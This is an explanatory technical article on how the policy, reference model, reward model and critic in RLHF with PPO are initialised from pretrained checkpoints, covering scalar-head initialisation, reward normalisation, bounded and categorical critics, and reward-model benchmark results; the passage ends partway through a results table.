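# Starting the critic, reward model and reference model from pretrained language-model checkpoints

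## Which models are involved, and where do their weights come from?

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number that rates the result, and shifts towards actions that score higher. For large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, this is usually the third stage of training. In the first stage, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over an enormous body of text. In the second, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to predict the tokens in example answers so that it imitates them. Engineers save the network's weights along the way, and a saved set from which further training can start is called a checkpoint. A base checkpoint has been through pretraining only, while an SFT checkpoint has also been through fine-tuning.

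The early standard form of the third stage was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with proximal policy optimization (PPO). In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) count four models that have to work together under PPO: a policy (the model being improved), a reference model, a reward model and a value model, also called the critic. They attribute much of the difficulty of training and scaling up the method to this coordination. All four models normally derive from the same pretrained weights or from close relatives, so anyone who sets up a run has to choose a starting checkpoint for each.

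### Answers as sequences of choices

Writing an answer fits easily into reinforcement learning's framework of states, actions and rewards. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines the state as the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action as the next token. The next state is the old one with that token appended, so the only randomness comes from the model's choice of token. The episode ends when the model produces an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. The reward is typically zero at every token except the last, where the finished answer receives one number.

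That number may come from a network trained on human preferences, a second language model acting as judge, or a rule or test, such as a check that a mathematical answer is correct or that a program passes its unit tests. A score from a rule or test is called a verifier reward.

If a 400-token answer receives a single high score at the end, the score alone does not show which tokens contributed to it. The critic helps identify them.

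### What each network does

The policy is the language model being trained. It takes the prompt and the answer so far and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Its weights change throughout the run, and it is the model people use afterwards.

The reference model has the same inputs and outputs as the policy, but it is a frozen copy of an earlier checkpoint, normally the one the policy started from. The training code runs it on the policy's answers to get the probability it gives each token, and doesn't use it to generate text.

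The reward model takes a prompt and a complete answer and outputs one number. It is trained before reinforcement learning begins and normally stays frozen during it.

The critic takes a prompt and an unfinished answer and predicts, at each token, the reward still to come. It trains alongside the policy because the right prediction changes as the policy changes.

The reward model and the critic have almost the same architecture. Each is a language model's stack of transformer layers, called the trunk, with the final vocabulary layer replaced by a small scalar head that outputs one number. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) describes a trained critic as effectively a per-token reward model.

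### How the reward model learns

People are bad at giving answers consistent marks. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, first asked for ratings from 1 to 10 and found that good labelers used the scale differently and that their marks drifted over time. They switched to asking which answer was best. Most later work shows labelers answers to the same prompt and turns their choices into pairs, each with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The reward model $r$ then minimises

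$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

averaged over all pairs, where $x$ is the prompt. This is the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons. It reads the gap between two scores as a probability: equal scores mean an even chance that a labeler prefers either answer, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Training widens the gap where the model ranks a pair wrongly or too timidly.

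The reward model's loss depends only on the differences between scores. Adding ten to every score would leave the loss unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary and developers have to set it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero. The choice matters to the critic because it has to predict scores on whatever scale the reward model uses.

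### One prompt through one PPO step

In the experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, which Huang and colleagues later reproduced with open models and code, the prompt is a Reddit post and the task is to summarise it. The policy writes a summary one token at a time. The reward model takes in the post and the summary and returns a score, which the code reads at the end-of-text token. In one example that Huang and colleagues logged, the score was 4.50.

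Next comes the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The code runs the same summary through the reference model and computes

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The log probability of a whole answer is a sum over its tokens, so the code can apply the penalty token by token. If the policy gives a token probability 0.30 and the reference model gives it 0.15, the log ratio is 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the value in the summarisation runs, the penalty lowers that token's reward by about 0.035. If the policy gives a token a lower probability than the reference model does, the token's reward rises slightly. Every position in the summary now has a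 reward, made up of these small adjustments and, at the end, the reward model's large score. The penalty is meant to keep the policy near text on which the reward model's scores are still meaningful.

The code then turns rewards into advantages. An advantage is the return that a choice leads to, minus the return that the policy would have expected at that point anyway. A positive advantage tells the update to make the token likelier, a negative one to make it rarer. The critic supplies the expectation, written $V(s_t)$ for the state $s_t$ before token $t$. The usual recipe for combining it with the rewards is generalised advantage estimation, or GAE, from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*:

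$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

The term $\delta_t$ is the critic's prediction error at one token, calculated as the reward $r_t$ plus the change in the critic's prediction. The discount $\gamma$ shrinks later rewards, but for language models it is commonly set to 1 and drops out. GAE adds up these errors from token $t$ to the end of the answer, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights on later errors shrink.

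An invented example shows how $\lambda$ changes the advantages. It uses a three-token answer and leaves out the KL penalty. The critic predicts 2.0 before the first token, 2.5 before the second and 4.0 before the third, and the answer then scores 4.5. The increases from each prediction to the next, and from the last prediction to the score, are 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5. With $\lambda = 0$, these increases are the advantages, so the second token gets most of the credit. With $\lambda = 1$, each advantage is the final score minus the prediction before that token, which gives 2.5, 2.0 and 0.5. The common setting of 0.95 gives roughly 2.4, 2.0 and 0.5.

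Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the correct policy update on average, even if the critic is inaccurate, but the update is noisy because each token's advantage depends on the random sampling of every later token. Lower values reduce the noise by relying more on the critic. Schulman and colleagues show that a $\lambda$ below 1 introduces bias only when the critic is inaccurate. They consider bias worse than noise, because more samples average out noise but don't remove a systematic error.

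The critic's starting weights matter here. Suppose a newly initialised critic predicts zero everywhere. Every surprise is then zero except the last. In a 48-token summary with $\lambda$ at 0.95, the first token receives $0.95^{47}$ of the final score, about 9%, solely because of its distance from the end.

With advantages in hand, the policy can learn. PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximises

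$$L = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy generated the answer. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage stops improving the objective once the token is 1.2 times as likely as before, and lowering the probability of a token with a negative advantage stops improving it at 0.8 times. The minimum ensures that clipping never removes the penalty for moving a probability in the wrong direction.

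The clip lets the algorithm take several passes over one batch of answers without changing the policy too much. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with the clip at 0.2, and 0.74 for the best variant with a KL penalty instead. With neither, the average was −0.39, pulled down by a very low score on one task.

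The reference model is separate from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the snapshot of the policy that PPO renews with every batch. The reference model normally stays fixed for the whole run. The clip limits how far the policy moves from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ in one step, while the KL penalty limits how far it drifts from the reference model in total.

The critic learns from the same batch. Its loss is the squared difference between its prediction at each token and a target computed from the rewards that followed. Huang and colleagues used batches of 512 summaries and trained the networks for four passes over each batch before the policy generated new summaries. A million summaries therefore made up about 2,000 batches.

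To judge whether a critic is any good, practitioners often look at its explained variance:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(G - V)}{\text{Var}(G)},$$

where $G$ is the return that actually followed and $V$ the prediction. It is the share of the variation in returns that the critic predicts. A perfect critic scores 1. One that always guesses the mean scores 0, and one whose predictions add more error than they remove falls below 0. Unlike the raw squared error, the figure does not depend on the scale of the rewards. It has a blind spot, though: a critic that is too high by the same amount everywhere still scores 1.

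### Why nobody starts from random weights

In the robotics work that produced PPO and GAE, training started from a random policy, which was accepted practice. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 64 units in the PPO comparison, and a simulated robot that moves at random still gets some feedback on its movements.

A randomly initialized language policy would get almost no useful reward signal. Ziegler and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so even their 24-token continuations allow about $10^{113}$ possible outputs, nearly all of them gibberish. A randomly initialized reference model would harm training, because the KL penalty would pull the policy towards random text.

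A reward model is hard to train from scratch because there is little human comparison data. Ziegler and colleagues had 5,000 comparisons for their style tasks and at most 60,000 for summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues released about 65,000. The models Stiennon and colleagues used were pretrained on 200–300 billion tokens. Without pretraining, a reward model would have to learn both English and what makes a good summary from the comparisons alone. Ziegler and colleagues start theirs from the language model because the reward model "needs to understand language", and *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) states as a general rule that reward models always require a pretrained language model as their base. These are arguments rather than measurements, but it is hard to think of evidence that would count against them.

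The critic's task is arguably harder still. It has to predict the score of a half-written summary, which depends on what the post was about, what the summary has covered so far and how this policy tends to finish its sentences. Pretraining gives a network most of the abilities this prediction requires, although it does not teach the network to predict rewards.

### How the usual recipe arose

It was settled from the start that the weights should come from a language model, but it took three OpenAI papers to work out which checkpoint to use.

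Ziegler and colleagues began with a GPT-2 model of 774 million parameters. For tasks that asked for a continuation in a given style, they first trained it further on a corpus of books. They used the resulting language model as the policy's starting point and as the reference model. The reward model also started from this language model, with a new, randomly initialized output layer. They kept collecting human labels during the run and retrained the reward model 19 times, each time starting again from the same language model and a new random layer. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the critic shared its weights with the policy.

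Ziegler and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in their main summarisation runs. They also tested a variant that started with SFT, but labelers preferred the version without it in 80% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 74% on news articles. This is only weak evidence against starting from an SFT checkpoint, because the preferred models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers were using copying as a quick check for accuracy.

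A year later, Stiennon and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3-style models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on human-written Reddit summaries. The policy, the reference model and the reward model all started from the resulting SFT checkpoint, with a new head added for the reward model. They made the critic a separate network and initialized it from the trained reward model. In their comparison, separate policy and critic networks earned more reward than a shared one but used more memory.

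OpenAI's InstructGPT project carried this over to general instructions, with policies of up to 175 billion parameters. Its paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), is often cited for the rule "everything starts from SFT", but the appendix describes a more complicated setup. The policies started from separate versions of the SFT models, not the ones used as baselines in the evaluation. These versions were trained for two passes over the demonstrations instead of sixteen, with 10% pretraining data mixed in, and also served as the reference models. According to the main text, the reward model started from the SFT model. According to the appendix, the final reward model started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 that the team had fine-tuned on nine public language datasets, a choice made "mostly for historical reasons", and starting from plain GPT-3 or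 from SFT gave similar results. Every policy's critic had 6 billion parameters and was initialised from the reward model, even when the policy was about thirty times larger.

| Work | Policy starts from | Reference model | Reward model starts from | Critic starts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | GPT-2, with extra training on books for style tasks | The policy's starting checkpoint | The same language model | No separate network: shares the policy's weights |
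| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | SFT checkpoint | The same SFT checkpoint | The same SFT checkpoint | The reward model |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | GPT-3 after SFT with 10% pretraining data | The policy's starting checkpoint | 6B GPT-3 fine-tuned on public datasets | The 6B reward model |
| Current training with a verifier reward | Base or SFT checkpoint | The policy's starting checkpoint, or none | None: a rule or test gives the score | Often none |

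Standard PPO software is still set up roughly as in the third row. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for PPO in the open-source library TRL, lists the policy, reference model, reward model and critic as four separate arguments. If the user supplies no reference model, the software copies the policy. But TRL now files its PPO trainer under "experimental", and practice has moved towards the last row. Where a test can check the answer, there is no reward model to train, and so none from which to start a critic. Yang and colleagues find that current training is dominated by methods without a critic, such as GRPO, which calculates advantages from the sampled rewards alone. Such a run may hold two networks in memory, or just the policy.

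## How is a scalar output added to a language model?

A run that does use a reward model or a critic needs a scalar head in place of the vocabulary layer. The vocabulary layer turns the hidden state at each position, a list of $d$ numbers, into one score for every token. The scalar head is a linear layer that turns the same hidden state into a single number:

$$v = w \cdot h + b.$$

$h$ is the hidden state, $w$ is a new list of $d$ weights, and $b$ is a bias that usually starts at zero. In the GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues used, $d$ is 1,280, so the new layer has 1,280 weights and a bias. The vocabulary layer it replaces has about 64 million weights.

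Each hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its position, so one pass through the network gives a number at every token. A critic uses all of these numbers, but a reward model's loss applies only at the end-of-text token, so nothing trains its outputs at other positions. Huang and colleagues found that these outputs were almost always negative. For one summary, they included −4.87 and −7.04, while the score at the end-of-text token was 0.65. An answer without an end-of-text token therefore has no meaningful score, so Huang and colleagues give it a fixed score of −1.

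### How large should the new weights be?

The trunk comes with pretrained weights, but $w$ is new and usually starts with random values. If each weight has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the output has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma\lVert h\rVert$, where $\lVert h\rVert$ is the length of the hidden state. With 2,048 hidden units of typical size 1, that length is $\sqrt{2048}$, or about 45. The initial outputs then have a standard deviation of about 1.0 if $\sigma$ is $1/\sqrt{2049}$, about 0.45 if it is 0.01, and about 0.02 if it is $1/2049$.

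If the critic has to predict rewards of −1 and +1 and the loss is half the squared error, always predicting 0 gives a loss of 0.5. Random outputs with spread $s$ raise the expected loss to $\tfrac12(1+s^2)$. This is 1.0 for the largest of the three heads, whose spread of 1.0 is as large as the rewards themselves, 0.60 for the middle one and 0.50 for the smallest. The errors may not average out within a run, because each run draws $w$ only once and similar hidden states give similar outputs. Nearly all the first predictions can therefore be too high, or nearly all too low.

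Papers disagree about the distribution of the reward head's starting weights. Stiennon and colleagues give it as $\mathcal{N}(0,\,1/(d+1))$. Huang and colleagues write $\mathcal{N}(0,\,1/\sqrt{d+1})$ and call the earlier version a minor typo, because OpenAI's released code has the square root. Huang and colleagues make the same remark in a blog post on OpenAI's 2019 code.

There may be no typo, because the second argument of $\mathcal{N}$ in statistics is conventionally the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. A variance of $1/(d+1)$ gives a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, which is what the code uses. The formula from Huang and colleagues describes the same weights if its second argument is a standard deviation, as it is in most programming libraries. Stiennon and colleagues also cite a 2010 paper by Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio, whose rule sets the variance to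 2 divided by the number of inputs plus outputs. For this head, that is $2/(d+1)$, which differs from $1/(d+1)$ only by the factor of 2. The ambiguity matters when copying the formula into code, since using $1/(d+1)$ as the standard deviation makes the initial weights of a 2,048-unit head about 45 times smaller.

According to the blog post, OpenAI's 2019 code initialized every weight and the bias of the critic's value head to zero, so the critic's first predictions were all zero.

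Even when the scale of the head's random starting values is fixed, the particular values drawn affect the trained reward model, as does the order of the data. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained each reward model with 3 to 10 random seeds and kept the one that did best on held-out comparisons.

### Setting the zero point of a reward model

Training leaves the zero point of the scores arbitrary, so it can differ between runs. Huang and colleagues trained their 2.8-billion-parameter reward model with four seeds, and its mean score on validation data varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2.4. They made human-written summaries average zero, as Stiennon and colleagues had done, by computing the finished model's mean score on the reference summaries in the SFT dataset and using the head's bias to subtract it.

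Because the shift makes reference summaries average zero, the fixed −1 for unfinished answers is somewhat worse than the score of a typical human summary. If ordinary summaries scored around −5 instead, the policy would gain by never ending its answers. Weak answers can still score below −1. On one Reddit post, the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gave −1.66 to the human summary and −3.42 to a summary from a small SFT model. The shift also helps a critic whose head starts at or near zero, because its first predictions are then closer to the average reward.

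Ziegler and colleagues fixed the scale as well, so that scores had mean 0 and variance 1 on answers from the original language model. In their code, as the blog post by Huang and colleagues describes it, the adjusted reward is

$$r' = g\,r + c, \qquad g = \frac{1}{s}, \qquad c = -\frac{m}{s},$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores before adjustment. The code did this both before and after training the reward model.

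Unlike a shift, rescaling changes the balance between reward and KL penalty and breaks the Bradley-Terry link between score gaps and probabilities. Doubling every score, for example, has the same effect on that balance as halving $\beta$. But Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model repeatedly during a run, and without a common scale the balance could have changed each time.

### Why a new head dominates the first updates

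A new head also affects how the trunk trains. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *S3AC*, using a critic built from a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. They trained the critic on finished answers with rewards of −1 or +1 before using it in reinforcement learning.

Training changes each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. For one token with reward $R$, let $e = v - R$ be the error and $\tfrac12 e^2$ the loss. Since $v = w\cdot h$, leaving out the bias, the chain rule gives

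$$\nabla_w = e\,h, \qquad \nabla_h = e\,w.$$

The first gradient updates the head, and the second passes back into the trunk. Both are scaled by the error $e$, so their relative size depends on $h$ and $w$. In the 2,048-unit example, $h$ has length 45, and $w$ has length 1.0, 0.45 or 0.02 depending on the starting scale. The head's gradient is therefore about 45, 100 or 2,000 times as long as the one entering the trunk.

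This ratio doesn't settle how much the trunk's weights move, because the signal can grow or shrink on its way back through the layers. So Shen and colleagues measured the gradients directly. Over the first 10 updates, the head accounted for more than 99% of the squared gradient norm, although it had only 2,048 weights. The norm is the length of all the gradients taken together, so the whole trainable part of the trunk had a gradient at most about a tenth as long as the head's. (They had frozen the attention layers, which therefore contributed nothing.)

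The imbalance interacts with gradient clipping, a common safeguard against sudden large updates. If the norm over all weights exceeds a threshold, the code multiplies every gradient by the threshold divided by the norm. In one set of runs the norm averaged 14.4 over the first 20 steps. A threshold of 1, common for policies, would multiply a gradient of that size by about 0.07. The head causes the excess, but the trunk's much smaller gradient shrinks by the same factor. Shen and colleagues therefore raised the critic's threshold to 10 and started the head with a standard deviation of $1/(d+1)$. They compared this start with three others, all with the threshold at 10:

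| Starting standard deviation | Mean loss, first 20 steps | Mean loss, last 20 steps | Steps clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 26.3% |
| $1/(d+1)$, about 0.0005 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.3% |
| $0.1/(d+1)$ | 0.47 | 0.23 | 1.8% |
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 2.0% |

With a standard deviation of 0.01, the critic did worse for its first 20 steps than a constant prediction of zero, which would have had a loss of 0.5. Most of the gap had closed by step 342. The three smaller starts are so close that their order may be noise, and any value near zero seems to work. Shen and colleagues did not include the larger $1/\sqrt{d+1}$ in this comparison.

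A likely reason small heads did better is that they start with smaller errors, and the error $e$ multiplies both gradients. The average gradient norm over the first 20 steps was 4.3 with the recommended start and 17.5 with 0.01. A near-zero head may also protect the trunk, since a large random $w$ pushes the hidden states in an arbitrary direction before the head has learned anything. The gradient imbalance can't explain the result, because shrinking $w$ makes the imbalance worse, and with $w$ at zero the trunk receives no gradient on the first step.

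The evidence for the higher clipping threshold is weaker. In a separate comparison on different answers, raising it from 1 to 10 cut the share of clipped steps from 99.7% to 12.5%. But early losses were 0.38 or 0.39, and the final loss was 0.20, with either threshold and with no clipping. Clipping therefore shrank the trunk's updates, as the algebra predicts, without visibly harming the critic's fit. This may be because Adam, the usual optimiser for these models, divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, which cancels much of a steady reduction. Shen and colleagues keep the threshold at 10 to protect against extreme gradients, and these results give no reason to change it.

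### Heads that restrict the output

Small initial weights keep the first predictions sensible, but a linear head can still output any number later in training, which makes it a poor match for verifier rewards. If every answer scores 0 or 1, the expected reward at any token must lie between 0 and 1, so a prediction of 1.4 is certainly wrong.

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, build the limits into the critic. They pass the linear output $z$ through a scaled arctangent:

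$$V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max}-R_{\min})\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac1\pi\arctan z\right).$$

For rewards between 0 and 1, outputs of −1, 0 and +1 become predictions of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so even a head with a starting spread of 1.0 makes fairly moderate first predictions. But confident predictions are harder to reach, because a prediction of 0.99 needs a $z$ of about 32.

Qi and colleagues first tested the bound on 1,460 maths problems that their 1.5-billion-parameter starting model could already solve. A sound training method should reach nearly full reward on such a set, so failure points to a fault in the method. They set $\lambda$ to 0.99 as a stress test, so that errors in the critic would bias the advantages. With a linear head, the critic predicted values outside the possible range and training was unstable, whereas training with the bound was stable and the reward approached 1.

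The bound also helped on a larger set of about 40,000 problems. When Qi and colleagues removed it from a run that was working well, the reward rose more slowly and accuracy fell on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. That run's critic also saw the reference answers, so the test doesn't isolate the bound's effect on an ordinary critic. The bound requires a known reward range. A rule or test normally provides one, but scores from a linear reward head have no fixed limits.

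*Start Classifying* (2026) replaces the single output with 101. Each stands for a narrow range of values, or bin, and together the bins cover −0.1 to 1.1. A softmax turns the 101 outputs into probabilities $p_i$, and the critic's prediction is the average of the bin centres $z_i$ weighted by these probabilities, $V = \sum_i p_i z_i$. PPO still receives a single number, so the policy update doesn't change.

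The critic now learns by classification. For each token, the code builds a target distribution $q$ from a narrow bell curve centred on the return, and training minimises the cross-entropy $-\sum_i q_i \log p_i$. For a return of 1, about half of the target falls in the bin containing 1 and most of the rest in the two bins beside it. The range extends beyond 0 and 1 to leave room for this smoothing. Otherwise, half of this curve would lie outside the range, and nearly all of the rest would fall in the last bin.

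The experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths-focused language model, and five sets of competition problems. The table gives average accuracy over 256 attempts per problem and the share of problems solved in at least one attempt. "One-hot" puts the whole target in one bin, "two-hot" splits it between the two nearest bins, and "two-bin" is a success-or-failure classifier.

| Model or critic | Average accuracy | Solved at least once |
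|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.62% | 40.74% |
| Scalar, squared error | 15.88% | 38.48% |
| Two-bin | 15.50% | 45.67% |
| One-hot, 101 bins | 14.86% | 43.55% |
| Two-hot, 101 bins | 17.55% | 45.00% |
| Smoothed, 101 bins | 18.74% | 48.06% |

PPO with the scalar critic more than tripled average accuracy but solved slightly fewer distinct problems than the untrained model. The smoothed critic improved both figures. The number of distinct problems solved is very sensitive to small gains on hard problems. Raising the chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 0.1% to 0.5% barely changes average accuracy, but it raises the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts from 23% to 72%.

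A scalar head can only push a given hidden state backwards or forwards along $w$, while 101 outputs can push it in many directions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the one-hot critic also has 101 outputs and its average accuracy is lower than the scalar critic's. The shape of the target also matters. Widening the bell curve from 0.75 to 1 bin width lowered average accuracy from 18.74% to 17.00%, and at 2 bin widths it was 16.48%, only slightly above the scalar critic. With a second model, Qwen3-4B-Base, the gain was smaller, from 15.33% to 17.18%.

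*Start Classifying* also checks the critics' predictions directly. The policy generated 256 continuations from each of 7,680 partial answers to estimate the true chance of success. The smoothed critic's Brier score, a squared-error measure for probabilities, was 19.4% lower than the scalar critic's. The gap was widest where the true chance was below one half, with a score of 0.121 for the smoothed critic and 0.296 for the scalar critic. The scalar critic overestimated the chance of success for answers that would probably fail, which shrinks the positive advantage when one of them succeeds.

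The paper presents balanced advantages as another benefit. Late in training, the average advantage was −0.597 for failures and +0.227 for successes with the scalar critic, and −0.466 and +0.458 with the smoothed critic. Balance is weak evidence of a critic's quality, and the comparison with measured success rates is more convincing. With $\lambda$ at 1, an accurate critic's advantages average zero, so the average size for failures divided by that for successes should equal the odds of success. The two sizes should be equal only when half the answers succeed.

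A categorical critic also keeps its predictions within a fixed range, so some of its benefit could come from the bound alone. The two-bin critic is a partial test of this, since its predictions also stay between 0 and 1, and its average accuracy was no better than the scalar critic's. But *Start Classifying* used $\lambda = 1$, where an extreme prediction distorts only the advantage at its own token. In the stress test by Qi and colleagues, which used $\lambda = 0.99$, such a prediction also affected the advantages of earlier tokens, and bounding the predictions stabilized training.

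## Which checkpoint should the reward model start from?

A scalar head can be added to any language model, so a developer can start a reward model from many different checkpoints. The starting checkpoint can be a base or SFT model, and it can differ from the policy in size or model family. The developer can also train the reward model on public preference data before using their own. These choices affect which biases the reward model keeps from pretraining and how accurately it ranks answers, though the most accurate reward model is not always the best one for training a policy.

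### Base checkpoint or fine-tuned checkpoint

The InstructGPT team reported similar results from plain GPT-3 and from an SFT checkpoint, without giving figures. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found a clear difference. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas. In five, the reward model scores four answers, only one of them acceptable, and gets credit if that one scores highest. Random guessing would earn 25%. The sixth covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.

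Malik and colleagues trained reward models from seven checkpoints on the same set of about 350,000 preference pairs, and the table gives the best run from each. The Allen Institute for AI built the Tulu 3 series of open models from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B base checkpoint. It trained them with SFT, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a reward model, and then reinforcement learning. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is Meta's fine-tuned version of the same base.

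| Reward model starts from | Average | Factuality | Maths | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 64.9 | 72.0 | 61.2 | 82.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B after SFT | 68.2 | 73.3 | 57.9 | 89.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B after DPO | 68.7 | 75.2 | 62.8 | 86.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B after reinforcement learning | 68.7 | 76.4 | 61.7 | 86.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 74.3 | 61.7 | 89.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B base | 68.2 | 69.9 | 68.3 | 83.1 |
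| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 73.3 | 74.7 | 71.6 | 79.8 |

Every fine-tuned checkpoint produced a reward model with a higher average score than its own base checkpoint did, by 3.3 to 7.9 points. Within the Tulu series, the stages after SFT added only half a point, which could easily come from picking the best of several runs. But Tulu's SFT checkpoint led to a lower maths score than its base did, and Qwen's Instruct checkpoint led to a lower safety score. A checkpoint's strengths also carry over to the reward model. The reward model from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen Instruct scored higher on maths than the one from the 70-billion-parameter Llama Instruct, which scored 69.9.

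The rest of the training recipe can matter more than the choice of checkpoint. The developer Skywork built a reward model on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that scored 84.1, 11 points above the best score Malik and colleagues got from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

### Extra pretraining on public preferences

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Anthropic prepared the reward model more directly, using a step it calls preference model pretraining ("preference model" is its term for a reward model). After ordinary pretraining, the network trains on millions of comparisons drawn from Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments, and Wikipedia edits that revert suspected vandalism. It then trains on the dataset for the target task, which typically has thousands or tens of thousands of pairs.

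The researchers measured the benefit of the extra pretraining on seven datasets: comparisons of summaries, a test of common sense and five sets of ethical questions. When the final stage used 500 pairs, the extra pretraining clearly improved accuracy for models above roughly 1 billion parameters and did not appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less.

The researchers got better results from the public data than plain rankings gave when they turned each pair in which text A beats text B into two new comparisons. A with the label "GOOD" should outscore A with the label "BAD", and B with the label "BAD" should outscore B with the label "GOOD". This raised accuracy after the final stage by about 5 percentage points with 500 pairs and 2 points with 5,000.

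Their explanation is that the network learns a fixed order of texts from rankings, then has to unlearn it when the next dataset ranks texts by other criteria. Each comparison in the converted data contains a single text under two labels, so the network never has to place different texts on a common scale. An experiment with synthetic data supported this explanation.

The source of the worse answers also mattered. Replacing the worse human-written answer in each Reddit pair with model-written text improved transfer to the common-sense test and, to a lesser degree, to the summary comparisons. Both of these datasets contain model-written text, as does the text a reward model scores during reinforcement learning. Results were mixed on the ethics questions, which contain no model-written text.

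A few months later, Anthropic put all its preference models through the extra stage, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The learning rate was a tenth of the pretraining rate in that stage and a hundredth of it in the final stage.

The gains shrank as the final dataset grew, so there is more reason to use a separate stage in a specialist field where experts can label only a few hundred pairs than when developers have hundreds of thousands, as Malik and colleagues did.

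### A reward model smaller than the policy

The InstructGPT team used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for the 175-billion-parameter policy. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, a 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable, which made it a poor starting point for the critic. A reward model and critic of that size would also have greatly increased the compute PPO needed. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward models trained stably over a wide range of learning rates and led to equally strong policies.

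Later figures also suggest that larger reward models are moderately more accurate. When Malik and colleagues moved from 8 to 70 billion parameters, the benchmark average rose by 4.0 points for reward models built on Tulu SFT and by 3.3 points for those built on Llama Instruct. Starting from Tulu SFT instead of the Llama base checkpoint had raised the average by about as much, without increasing the compute needed to run the model.

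### A reward model from another lineage

Malik and colleagues then used 17 of their reward models to train policies with PPO, each starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT. They also tested the reward models in best-of-16 sampling, where the Tulu model writes 16 answers to a prompt and the reward model picks one. The table shows the runs whose reward models were trained at the same learning rate for a single pass over their data. The last two columns cover different sets of tasks, so their scores are not comparable with each other. Before PPO, Tulu 3 8B SFT averaged 54.1 on the tasks in the final column.

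| Reward model starts from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 71.9 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
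| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

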